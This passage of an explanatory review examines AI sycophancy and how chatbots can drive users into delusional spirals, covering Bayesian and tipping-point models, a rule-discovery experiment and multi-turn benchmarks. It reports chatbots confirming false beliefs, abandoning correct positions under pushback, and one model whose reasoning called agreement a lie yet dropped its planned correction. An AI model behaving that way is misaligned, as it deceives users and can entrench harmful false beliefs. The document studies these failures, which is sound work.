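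When π = 1 and the bot fabricates, its replies carry no information about vaccines, and half of the users end up convinced of each view. A user's first stated opinion matches her final belief about 74% of the time, so Chandra and colleagues slightly overstate its influence when they attribute her final belief to it. The first agreeing reply raises her confidence in that opinion to only 60%, and she may well express the opposite one in the next round.

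### What a suspicious user can do

The informed user can discount agreement. Suppose for simplicity that she knows π is 0.5. If the fabricating bot contradicts her, the reply must be impartial, because a sycophantic reply never contradicts her, so she gives it the full factor of 1.5. If the bot agrees with her, the reply could be impartial or sycophantic, so the correct factor is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

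In the simulation, the user has to infer how sycophantic the bot is (π) from how often it agrees with her. When π is high, she notices quickly and stops learning from the bot, so her confidence in the false belief stays near 50%. When π is moderate, enough replies are honest for her to keep listening, and occasionally a run of flattery and misleading facts raises her confidence above 99%.

These accidents must be rare, because a Bayesian who correctly understands her source is right about 99 times in 100 when she is 99% sure. So an informed user who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false claim, averaged over the sycophancy rates she initially considered possible. In Konigsberg's version, fewer than 0.2% of informed users held the false belief with that confidence after 50 rounds, at any sycophancy rate.

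The naive user has no such protection because she is wrongly certain that π is zero, and even a hundred agreeing replies in a row would not make her doubt it. Her 50% spiral rate thus comes from updating flawlessly on an assumption she can never revise. Most people would hesitate to call that perfect rationality, and the informed user is the better test of the paper's title. She is also vulnerable, but only slightly. Chandra and colleagues answer that slight increases matter at scale, quoting OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

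Surprisingly, the factual bot misleads informed users more often than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect statistically than fabrication, so the user is slower to recognise it. A second reason is that the selected facts are still true, which makes each reply stronger evidence. At π = 0.5, an agreeing reply from the factual bot should multiply her odds by 0.72/0.52, or 1.38, compared with 1.14 for the fabricating bot. She is right to update more on each reply, and doing so usually brings her closer to the truth, but an unlucky run of replies also moves her further from it. The factual bot's higher spiral rate therefore doesn't mean that an informed user would be better off with the fabricating one.

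### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to "Bayesian persuasion", a result the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In their example, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its outcome honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

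Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though she has made no error and knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the test.

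The prosecutor can change how often the judge's belief reaches the threshold at which she acts, but not her average belief. Across all 100 defendants that average is still 30%, because she assigns a 50% chance of guilt to 60 of them and zero to the other 40. The 99% threshold plays the same role in the chatbot model, so a bot can make the user's belief reach it more often even when the user understands the bot's strategy.

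The comparison is imperfect because the prosecutor wants convictions, whereas the bot supports whatever the user said last. It also applies only to the informed user. The naive user is more like a judge who believes the prosecutor chose the test by tossing a coin.

Konigsberg argues that an informed user may protect herself and still mislead other people. In his extension, each user talks for ten rounds with a friend who assumes she is an ordinary honest source. When a naive user had consulted a fully sycophantic bot, her friend ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if she had consulted an impartial bot. An informed user's friend ended up 9.8 points less confident.

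Konigsberg calls this contagion, and compares the informed user to someone who carries a disease without symptoms. But the measure does not distinguish passing on a falsehood from having nothing to pass on. At π = 1, about half of the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood, so together they give their friends evenly balanced evidence. The informed users, who are all undecided, do the same. Their friends miss what an impartial bot would have taught them, which is a real loss, but they don't become deluded.

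### Confidence without progress

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user receives some true information whenever π is below 1. Batista and Griffiths analyse an assistant that gives her none, because it draws its examples as if her stated hypothesis were true, though it never exaggerates either. Their user considers several hypotheses and states one, again with probability proportional to her belief in it. If she saw enough examples from the real process instead, she would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth.

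Batista and Griffiths prove that a perfectly rational user's belief in each hypothesis, averaged over everything she might have said and seen, is the same after a sycophantic reply as before it. The AI picks a hypothesis according to her beliefs and then an example according to that hypothesis, so each example appears exactly as often as she already expected, and updating on it doesn't change her beliefs on average.

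This assistant can still change individual users' beliefs. Suppose that 1,000 users each assign a 30% probability to the right rule and 70% to a wrong one. After long conversations with the assistant, about 300 will be sure of the right rule and 700 of the wrong one. The average belief in the right rule is still 30%, but everyone is much more confident than before.

The two models of sycophancy give very different results for users who start out sceptical. The table shows a user's chance of ending up certain of the false claim in a long enough conversation. Both columns use the likelihoods of 2/5 and 3/5 and assume the bot is sycophantic in every reply.

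| Starting belief in the false claim | Bot that always supports the stated opinion | Bot that gives examples as if the opinion were true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 26% | 40% |
| 31% | 10% | 31% |
| 23% | 3% | 23% |
| 12% | 0.06% | 12% |

A sceptic usually voices the true claim. The first bot supports it every time, so she quickly settles on the right answer. The second supports it only 60% of the time, as realistic evidence would, so she has more time to go from doubting the false claim to believing it. Which bot is closer to a real chatbot matters a great deal for outlandish beliefs, such as having broken the world's encryption, because most people start out sceptical of them.

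### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Each person saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave another sequence that obeyed the rule, and the person guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers are even.

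Most people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. The chatbot gave one group sequences that fitted their guess, such as 8-10-12, and another group sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third group received random even numbers, and a fourth used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Next sequence | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
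| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Breaks the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fits the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm every guess. Its users grew slightly more confident and rarely found the rule, while people who saw random sequences found it five times as often. Most of that group still failed, but their confidence had fallen sharply, so they at least knew they hadn't found the rule.

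The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. People whose guesses the chatbot confirmed gained far more confidence than those whose guesses it contradicted, as Batista and Griffiths had predicted, and this held among people who never found the rule. The difference in discovery between those two groups (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be chance. The fivefold difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from an exploratory comparison. More people also dropped out of the random-sequence group, where 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

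A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking enthusiastically but not told which sequences to give. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share in the default group. The choice of examples kept people from finding the rule, and flattery in itself does not seem to have been the problem. A chatbot may choose confirming examples for reasons other than sycophancy. For example, Batista and Griffiths suggest that it might treat a stated guess as a request to illustrate it.

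The puzzle is also unusually favorable to the argument, because confirming examples mislead people most when their guess is a special case of the true rule. Any example that fits such a guess also fits the rule, so it can't reveal that the guess is too narrow. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task is abstract and the stakes are low. The experiment shows that selected examples can raise confidence, but three rounds are too few to tell whether the effect would keep growing.

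### Where real users differ

The simulated user voices each opinion in proportion to her belief in it. Many people would instead state whichever view they find more likely, which makes spirals easier. At π = 0.2, the fabricating bot's average reply strengthens a false belief only once that belief reaches 90%, because below that the user voices the truth too often. If she always states the likelier view, the false belief only has to exceed 50%. The model doesn't cover users who ask neutral questions, which give the bot no opinion to support.

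Another large simplification is that the model covers only one yes-or-no question. Konigsberg notes that real beliefs depend on one another, so distortions could compound across them in ways that a binary model can't represent. The bot in the model also can't suggest new ideas. Much of Allan Brooks's theory took shape during his conversation with ChatGPT, so the chatbot did more than push him towards one side of a question he already had.

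The naive user also treats each reply as independent evidence, even if the bot has made the same point ten times. Real users seem more cautious. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) estimates that the average person in an experiment on AI credibility labels for online information gave an AI prediction 0.49 times the weight of their own first impression. If a chatbot user gave each reply half the log-odds used in the model, she would need 23 net agreeing replies to reach 99% instead of 12. The thresholds of 1/6 and 5/12 would stay the same, since honest and sycophantic replies would lose weight equally.

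Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, object that all earlier models of these spirals leave out every influence except the chatbot. If the user also received one honest, independent fact per round from outside the conversation, as informative as one of the bot's, the threshold for a self-sustaining belief would double, to 1/3 for the fabricating bot and 5/6 for the factual one. With two such facts per round, no rate would be high enough for the factual bot to sustain a false belief. Outside sources help only if they are better informed than the user. In the paper's simulated network, people who talk only with others in the same position stay deluded.

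Checking facts may also change how the chatbot behaves. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised to users who can check its answers. If users check at a constant rate, the company does best if its AI exaggerates by moving its answers away from what users already believe. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers, even though agreement itself earns no reward. A user who looks things up only when the chatbot contradicts her might therefore encourage sycophancy.

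The simulated user never forgets, so a reply that agreed with her in round 3 still counts in full at round 100. If 5% of her log-odds faded each round instead, a false belief would tend to settle around 94% with a fabricating bot at π = 0.5, and it would reach 99% only if, by chance, a run of replies strongly favored it.

Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist being misled. If even she is vulnerable, they argue, it is no surprise that humans are. This argument works for the informed user, who makes the best possible use of what the bot tells her, but it is weaker for the naive user. An ordinary person who distrusts computers, forgets most of what they say and asks a sister for her opinion would often do better than the naive user. Knowing that a chatbot flatters is also not enough to make someone an informed user. Brooks continued to spiral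 after he came to suspect that ChatGPT was sycophantic. The simulated user knows the bot's strategy completely, and a warning label would tell people far less than that.

Other departures from Bayes' rule make people more vulnerable. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled someone who tends to misread new evidence as support for what she already believes, and showed that she can become nearly certain of a falsehood even with an infinite supply of information. With the likelihoods used here, a firmly convinced user will sustain a false belief even with an impartial bot if she misreads more than one in six of its contrary replies. The threshold is the same for a fabricating bot, because it makes no difference whether the bot or the user turns a contrary fact into an agreeable one.

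In *Playing games with knowledge*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) list motivated reasoning and confirmation bias among the factors that could change the results for real users. They also replaced the artificial bot with GPT-4o while keeping the simulated Bayesian user. GPT-4o produced almost no spirals with its default settings, but when a prompt told it to be highly sycophantic, all 200 simulated users became more than 90% sure of the false claim within 30 turns.

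That second result depends on how one reads vague replies. About four in ten of the sycophantic GPT-4o's replies neither confirmed nor denied the claim, and Beaumaster and Schrater counted them as confirmation. When they instead counted these replies as what they call neutral, the spiral rate fell from 100% to 55.8%. But every reply in this model has to be evidence for or against the claim, so the alternative counts vague replies as disagreement. The true rate is probably between the two.

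In all of these simulations, π stays constant throughout. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy varies with the user's satisfaction, and spirals then develop faster. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* also objects that both models explain the passage from doubt to delusion with heuristic arguments and case studies. The drift calculation partly answers this objection for a fixed π by giving the strength at which a false belief starts to reinforce itself. It does not cover a chatbot whose sycophancy changes along with the user's belief.

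## Is there a tipping point?

In the linear equation for small effects, a user's lean fades if the feedback gain is below the return rate and grows forever if it is above. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* keeps the feedback gain but replaces the constant return rate with a pull that strengthens as the user becomes more certain. Ghosh and colleagues, who wrote it, reuse its equation in *Teacher Knows It Best*. In the symmetric case, with no outside evidence, it is

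change in H per unit of time = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

where H is the user's log-odds on the false claim and a is the feedback gain, now per unit of time. The rate r sets the strength of the pull back to 50%. The hyperbolic sine, sinh(H), is half the difference between e^H and e^−H. It is almost equal to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large.

The sinh term is equivalent to assuming that, away from the chatbot, the user's probability closes its distance from 50% at a constant rate of 2r. On the log-odds scale, this pull is much stronger near certainty, because going from 99% to 98% subtracts 0.7 log-odds, while going from 60% to 59% subtracts only 0.04.

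For a user close to 50%, sinh(H) is about H, so the right-hand side becomes (a − 2r) × H. A small lean therefore shrinks if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it, which puts the threshold at a = 2r. Above the threshold, the lean grows until the pull catches up with the feedback, where a × H = 2r × sinh(H). With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and solving the equation for larger gains gives these results for a user who leans towards the claim:

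| Gain a | Belief settles at | Opposing push needed to dislodge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% | none |
| 1.1 | 68% | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 3.2 | 95% | 2.8 |
| 10.8 | 99% | 22 |

The push is measured in log-odds per unit of time. A user who leans against the claim settles the same distance below 50%, so at a gain of 2 she ends up at 10%.

These confidences are moderate, though the paper calls the resulting convictions "unshakeable". At twice the threshold gain, the user is still only 90% sure. To reach the 99% that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral, the gain must be almost eleven times the threshold. Someone who is 90% sure that her family is spying on her can still do a lot of damage, but she isn't totally convinced. The ceiling is also an assumption. If the pull grew only in proportion to H, as in the linear equation, nothing would stop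 the belief at 90%.

Nothing sudden happens at the threshold either. At a gain of 1.01, the belief takes a long time to settle at 56%. If a developer slowly raised the gain, users' final beliefs would spread away from 50% quickly but without a jump.

### Why lowering the gain may not bring a user back

Most people do not start out neutral about an outlandish claim. In the asymmetric version of the model, belief moves towards the claim at a rate r1 and away from it at a rate r2, and without a chatbot it settles at r1/(r1 + r2). For example, if r1 is 0.2 and r2 is 0.8, the user's belief settles at 20%.

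If she starts using a chatbot with a gain of 3, her belief falls to about 1.5%, because she already leans against the claim and the chatbot amplifies that lean. But at this gain her belief can also settle at 86%. If a forged document, a persuasive friend or a sleepless week pushes it above the dividing line of 67%, the feedback raises it to 86% and keeps it there after the original cause is gone.

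Suppose the developer then makes the chatbot less sycophantic. At a gain of 2.7, her belief is still at 80%. The upper resting point disappears when the gain drops below about 2.66, and her belief then falls to about 2%. If the developer restores the gain to 3, she stays sceptical. Her belief at a gain of 3 can therefore be 1.5% or 86%, depending on its history. This dependence is called hysteresis, and a change in the number or stability of resting points is called a bifurcation.

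In this example, raising the gain alone never makes the sceptic believe the claim. Something else has to push her over the dividing line, and sycophancy then keeps her there. Someone whose belief already rests above 50% without the chatbot needs no such push, and their belief rises and falls smoothly with the gain.

### Noise and outside evidence

The symmetric model is easier to picture as a ball rolling in a landscape. Below the threshold, the landscape has one valley, at 50%. Above the threshold, there is a ridge at 50% with a valley on each side, so physicists call this a double-well model. Outside evidence tilts the landscape, and noise, such as coming across an article by chance or a change of mood, shakes the ball.

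Just above the threshold, the valleys are so shallow that noise can easily move a user from one to the other. At a gain of 2, the ridge between them is nearly 90 times as high as at 1.1. The average time before a user crosses the ridge grows exponentially with its height, so noise that often changes a user's mind at 1.1 might almost never do so at 2. The same noise also determines which valley a neutral user enters first.

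*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* also shows that outside evidence can reverse a delusional belief if it is strong enough. The last column of the table gives the strength needed. With r = 0.5, one unit of time is how long it takes a user's belief to move 63% of the way back to 50% when she is away from the chatbot. If that is a week, then reversing her belief at a gain of 2 takes more than 0.90 log-odds of contrary evidence per week, or roughly one new fact a week that is two and a half times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The evidence has to continue until her belief falls below 50%, after which the chatbot's feedback lowers it towards 10% without further evidence. If the evidence stops sooner, her belief returns to 90%.

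That last step requires the chatbot to echo her doubts as readily as it echoed her suspicions, but the chatbot might not do so, because it tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies.

### When satisfaction makes the chatbot more sycophantic

So far the gain has been fixed. Paul Gallacher's extension, *When Sycophancy Becomes Endogenous* (2026), instead lets sycophancy vary with the user's satisfaction. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this coupling can both speed up spirals and make sycophancy arise from the interaction itself.

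An invented version of the coupling, added to the symmetric equation with r = 0.5, shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a more certain user is more pleased by agreement and that the chatbot responds to this, so that

gain = baseline gain + 0.3 × H²

A small lean still grows only if the baseline gain is above 1. But just above that threshold, the user's belief now climbs to 97% instead of settling near 50%, because greater certainty raises the gain, which raises certainty further. If the developer then cuts the baseline gain to 0.8, the belief drops only to 96%. It returns to 50% only if the baseline gain falls below about 0.54.

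This happens because near 50%, sinh(H) is about H + H³/6, and the H³/6 term stops the growth when the gain is fixed. The coupling adds 0.3 × H³ in the other direction, which outweighs that term. With any coefficient below 1/6, the onset would be gradual again. So whether this model has a dramatic tipping point depends on how strongly the chatbot's sycophancy responds to the user, as well as on how sycophantic it is at the start.

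At a baseline gain of 0.8, anyone who starts below about 79% drifts back to 50%. A developer who tested the revised chatbot only on new users with mild suspicions would therefore see those suspicions fade and might conclude that the problem was solved, even though existing users remained at 96%.

### Talking to other people as well

A user who also listens to friends is influenced by them as well as by the chatbot. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues model a social network in which each person's belief follows the double-well equation and is also drawn towards their neighbours' beliefs. A few well-connected "teachers" instead ignore everyone else and move towards the truth at a constant speed. They pull their neighbours with them until the delusional resting point disappears and the rest of the network follows. The paper derives a formula for when this happens, which agrees well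 with simulations of large networks.

A tipping point exists in this model only if

(a − teachers' pull) / (2 × √(r1 × r2))

is at least 1. Ghosh and colleagues call this ratio the resilience constant. The default settings for their first simulations are a = 1, r1 = 0.8 and r2 = 0.4, which make it at most 0.88. At those settings there is only one resting belief, which is about 77% without teachers. The teachers do bring the network out of its delusion, but they do it by moving that single resting point gradually, with no threshold to cross.

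The paper also considers how best to allocate a fixed budget, defined as the teachers' share of network connections multiplied by their speed. It recommends a few very well-connected, fast-moving teachers over many slow ones. This follows if the teachers start out more deluded than the belief at which the network tips. If they start closer to the truth than that, many slow teachers are better under the same formula, because each is useful from the beginning.

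The advice also assumes that a teacher's pull on a believer keeps growing as their opinions get further apart. A teacher who is 99.99% sure the claim is false would then pull harder than one who is 80% sure, but in the bounded-confidence models the believer would stop listening. The formula also fails on networks made of tight local clusters, as groups of friends often are.

### Many users and one chatbot

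Feedback can also run through a chatbot that learns from all its users at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating the same number. Each person makes noisy but unbiased measurements and never talks to the other people. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

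Like a user who treats a chatbot's echo as new evidence, each person double-counts their own belief when it comes back in the broadcast. The AI then takes their increased confidence as news, and broadcasts that too. If the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ1 and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ2, one trip round the loop multiplies old confidence by

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

At 0.9, the echoes of any one measurement die away while new measurements keep arriving, so everyone converges on the truth. At 1.1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements add up only linearly, so early measurements dominate forever and the group becomes certain of a value that is not exactly right. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. With a single user, the product of the two weights has to exceed 1, so at least one party must trust the other more than itself.

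Under the theorem, the group has zero chance of settling on exactly the true value, but it might settle very close to it. With 100 users, equal weights and a product of 1.1, the typical error is only about a fiftieth of the noise in a single measurement, because the early errors of so many users largely cancel. Serious mistakes would require something that pushes many users in the same direction, such as a shared misconception. The AI in this model also isn't sycophantic in the usual sense, since it tells everyone the same thing.

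Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and a central "authority" that gathered and summarised their beliefs. The agents began in two camps on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, and after 200 rounds they held nearly the same view. In logs of real ChatGPT use, the researchers found sustained drops in the diversity of users' messages after new model versions appeared, though diversity rose over time in some cases. Both results concern loss of diversity and do not demonstrate convergence on a falsehood.

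### Would people show the same threshold?

A modeller's choice of equation can determine whether a simulation has a tipping point. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents discuss a fictional policy. Language models wrote and interpreted the messages, but a separate averaging rule updated each agent's belief. They proved that such a rule cannot produce a tipping point. As expected, when they raised the share of agents with fixed beliefs from 5% to 40%, the other agents' average belief rose smoothly with all four language models. This result is weak evidence of how the models would behave if they updated their own beliefs, and Akbar and colleagues cite other work in which groups of language models did reach tipping points.

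Their experiment also shows that a small bias can move a group a long way without any threshold. When every agent was easily persuaded, the group should have settled near its starting average of 50%. But the models slightly distorted each message when writing or reading it. With GPT-5.4, the distortions largely cancelled out and the group settled at 50%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they mostly went one way and the group settled at 15%, and with Llama 4 Scout the group settled at 1%.

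Psychologists have looked for tipping points in attitudes for decades, usually with the cusp model, a close relative of the double well. One variable, such as the information a person has, pushes the attitude one way or the other. A second determines whether the attitude changes smoothly or has two stable states. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) describes a version in which the second variable is attention. At low attention, an opinion follows outside influence smoothly, but at high attention it shows hysteresis. The opinion of a user who spends all day on one idea might therefore have two stable states even if the chatbot doesn't flatter her.

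*Complex systems research in Psychology* lists the signs, known as catastrophe flags, that would support such a model. They include sudden jumps, people clustering at two positions with few in between, hysteresis, and critical slowing down, in which recovery from a disturbance takes longer as the threshold approaches. In the symmetric model with r = 0.5, a small lean fades five times more slowly at a gain of 0.9 than at 0.5. Researchers could look for this slowing by measuring how long users take to return to baseline after a burst of flattery.

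No single flag is decisive, because one very persuasive reply can cause a sudden jump, and two clusters can form under a linear model if people move in opposite directions. Hysteresis would be better evidence, but testing for it means making a chatbot more agreeable and then less agreeable while tracking the same people's beliefs, which raises ethical problems if those beliefs are delusional. *Sudden transitions in attitudes* argues for combining several flags with direct statistical fits, and reports that large data sets on political attitudes support the cusp model. These findings make thresholds in people plausible, but they don't show that sycophancy moves anyone across one.

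The cusp model has also proved hard to apply. *Quantitative Agent Based Model of Opinion Dynamics* notes that researchers have variously identified its second variable as emotional involvement, the strength of preconceptions or the importance of the issue, all of which are difficult to quantify. The feedback gain is hard to quantify too. Nobody has measured a or r for a person talking to a chatbot, and Ghosh and colleagues check their formulas only against simulations of their own equations. The closest to a measurement is the model that Mehta and colleagues fitted to donated chat logs.

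Measuring the ratio of gain to pull would not be enough to predict when a user is in danger, because the model's unit of time has no stated length in turns. At a gain of 1.5 and r = 0.5, a small lean doubles every 1.4 units. If a unit is one turn, a faint suspicion becomes a firm belief within an afternoon, and a 30-turn test should detect the change easily. The same process takes months if a unit is a week of heavy use, and a 30-turn test would show almost no change.

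## How do language models' answers change over many turns?

The tipping-point models predict how a user's belief responds to a chatbot, but they take the chatbot's behaviour as given. Multi-turn tests examine that behaviour directly. A simulated user, usually another language model, argues with a chatbot for a set number of turns. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the chatbot flipped, meaning it abandoned its earlier position under pressure.

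If agreement compounds within the chatbot's replies, each small concession should make the next one more likely. The chance that the chatbot abandons its position, given that it has held it so far, should then rise from turn to turn. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. Most tests instead report a running total, such as the share of conversations that contain a flip by turn 25, and that total cannot fall even if the hazard does.

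Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance of flipping on each turn. It gets through 25 turns without flipping in 0.95^25, or 28%, of conversations, so it flips in the other 72%, even though the risk never rises. The table compares it with two other invented chatbots. The first one's chance of flipping rises steadily from 0.4% on turn 1 to 10% on turn 25. The second one's chance is 30% divided by the turn number, so it falls from 30% on turn 1 to 15% on turn 2 and 1.2% on turn 25.

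| Flipped by turn | Constant chance | Rising chance | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 6% | 53% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 25 | 72% | 74% | 71% |

These chatbots would look the same in a test that reported only the total at turn 25. If the test stopped at turn 5, the chatbot that gives in more as the conversation goes on would look safest.

### Short tests with scripted pushback

The best-known tests of 2025 used few turns and fixed scripts. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues) challenged models' answers to maths and medical questions at four levels of strength, from plain contradiction to a made-up citation. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu and colleagues) used multiple-choice dialogues. *SYCON Bench* (Hong and colleagues) put 17 models through five rounds of prewritten disagreement and recorded the round in which each model first abandoned its stance (the turn of flip) and how often it changed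 sides (the number of flips). Larger models resisted the disagreement better, and the training that turns a language model into an assistant made flips more common.

Scripted objections can differ in more ways than their designers intended. SycEval reported more sycophancy on maths questions when the user objected before the model answered (61.75%) than when the user objected afterwards (56.52%), and attributed the gap to timing. But Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the two mildest versions, only the early objection named a particular answer. They tested small open-weight models with objections that differed in one respect at a time. Naming an answer made the models follow the user more often, by 14 to 49 percentage points on average. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five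 set-ups.

Flip counts also depend on which model grades the answers. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, repeated SycEval's strongest challenge on 400 questions with one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 answers counted as sycophantic, but only 40 did when the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same set. In nine of those 40, the challenge led the model from a wrong answer to the right one. Another 11 were grading errors in which the model never gave way.

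SYCON Bench has a similar problem with warranted updating, because its simulated user never offers a good reason to change position. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its flip rule to 55 conversations in which the user supplies valid new evidence. The rule counted flips in 25 of them, and in 14 of those the model had updated as it should.

### Twenty-five turns with a persistent user

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the longest adaptive test of this kind. It used 100 questions that rest on a false assumption, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who sincerely holds the mistaken belief. On each turn, it read the chatbot's last reply, picked one of 24 tactics (23 fallacies and plain disagreement) and wrote a single sentence. The simulated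 user had to make a new argument every time and could not be persuaded.

Claude Sonnet 5 also scored how firmly each reply held the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A reply scored 0 only if it stated the false belief as a general truth in the chatbot's own voice, and this counted as a flip. The conversation ended at the first flip or after 25 turns.

The totals rose for every model as conversations got longer. For the four commercial models, they ranged from 0% to 51% after five turns and from 20% to 97% after 25. These totals also give a rough average chance of a flip per turn among the conversations still going. The last column includes a few first replies, between 2% and 8% on the false assumptions, in which the model did not state the correct position.

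| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 | Total by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False assumptions** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 65% |
| **Stereotypes** | | | | | | |
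| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 2% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | 20% |

In every row, the chance of flipping per turn was lower after turn 10 than in turns 6–10. If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept flipping at the rate of its first five turns, its total on false assumptions would have reached 93% instead of 74%. So the totals keep rising, as Tang and colleagues stress, but more slowly than they would if the chance stayed constant. Some of the later figures come from very few conversations. By turn 10, only seven of Gemini's 100 conversations about false assumptions were still going.

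### Why a falling chance does not rule out compounding

The average chance that an answer flips on a given turn can fall even if that chance never falls in any single conversation. Suppose that half of the questions are easy to flip, at 20% per turn, and half are hard, at 1%. On turn 1 the average chance is 10.5%. By turn 11 most of the easy ones have flipped, so the average among the rest is 3%, and by turn 25 it is about 1%. Even if the chance for the hard half rose from 0.5% to 2% over the 25 turns, the average would still fall from about 10% to about 2%.

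Questions seem to differ in how easily pushback changes a model's answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed a model's earlier answer followed by one line of pushback, then compared the result with the same replay without the pushback, in about 760,000 runs across eleven models. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed a model's answer about 40 percentage points more often on moral questions it answered inconsistently without pushback than on those it always answered the same way. In a long test, the answers to the uncertain questions would therefore change early.

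Sorting can only lower the average chance of a flip, so the best evidence in SPINE that a longer conversation can make a model more likely to flip, before sorting lowers the average, comes from two cases where the rate rose. Gemini's chance of a flip on false assumptions doubled from 15% per turn to 32% in turns 6–10, far more than luck would explain. On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra did not flip in the first five turns, then flipped in ten conversations over the next five. At a constant 2% per turn, it would have flipped about eight times in turns 2–5.

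These results still don't show that the model's earlier concessions made it more likely to give in later. The simulated user might have needed a few turns to find an argument that worked, or might have become more emotional. Later on, it might have run short of good arguments, which would bring the chance of the model giving in back down.

Other tests suggest that how answers change over many turns depends on the model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) had models decide at each of 20 steps whether to keep waiting or to eat, with no user arguing against them. For GPT-4o-mini, the chance of choosing to eat stayed low and nearly flat. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, it peaked in the first few steps. For Llama 3.1 8B, it also peaked early but rose again towards the end.

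Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis, the statistics of how long something lasts before it fails, to nine models facing up to eight hostile follow-up questions. A sudden change of direction from one user message to the next sharply raised the chance of a wrong answer. Greater cumulative change across the user's messages seemed to protect the model, and the researchers suggest that the model adapts. A simpler explanation is that cumulative change can only grow with each turn, so the largest values come from conversations that have already survived a long time.

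### Weakening, recovery and the answer the model still has

Counting flips misses replies that concede a lot without stating the false belief. Claude Sonnet 5 did not flip in 79 of the stereotype conversations, but in 61 of those its position weakened markedly at some point, either dropping at least two points on the scale or staying near the bottom for two turns. Tang and colleagues found that such drops did not reliably predict a later flip, and that the models that resisted pressure best were also more likely to recover after conceding.

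That pattern looks more like anchoring than compounding. The anchor may also survive the flip. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some models produce before replying. In 50% to 89% of the flips they analysed, depending on the model and question type, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note.

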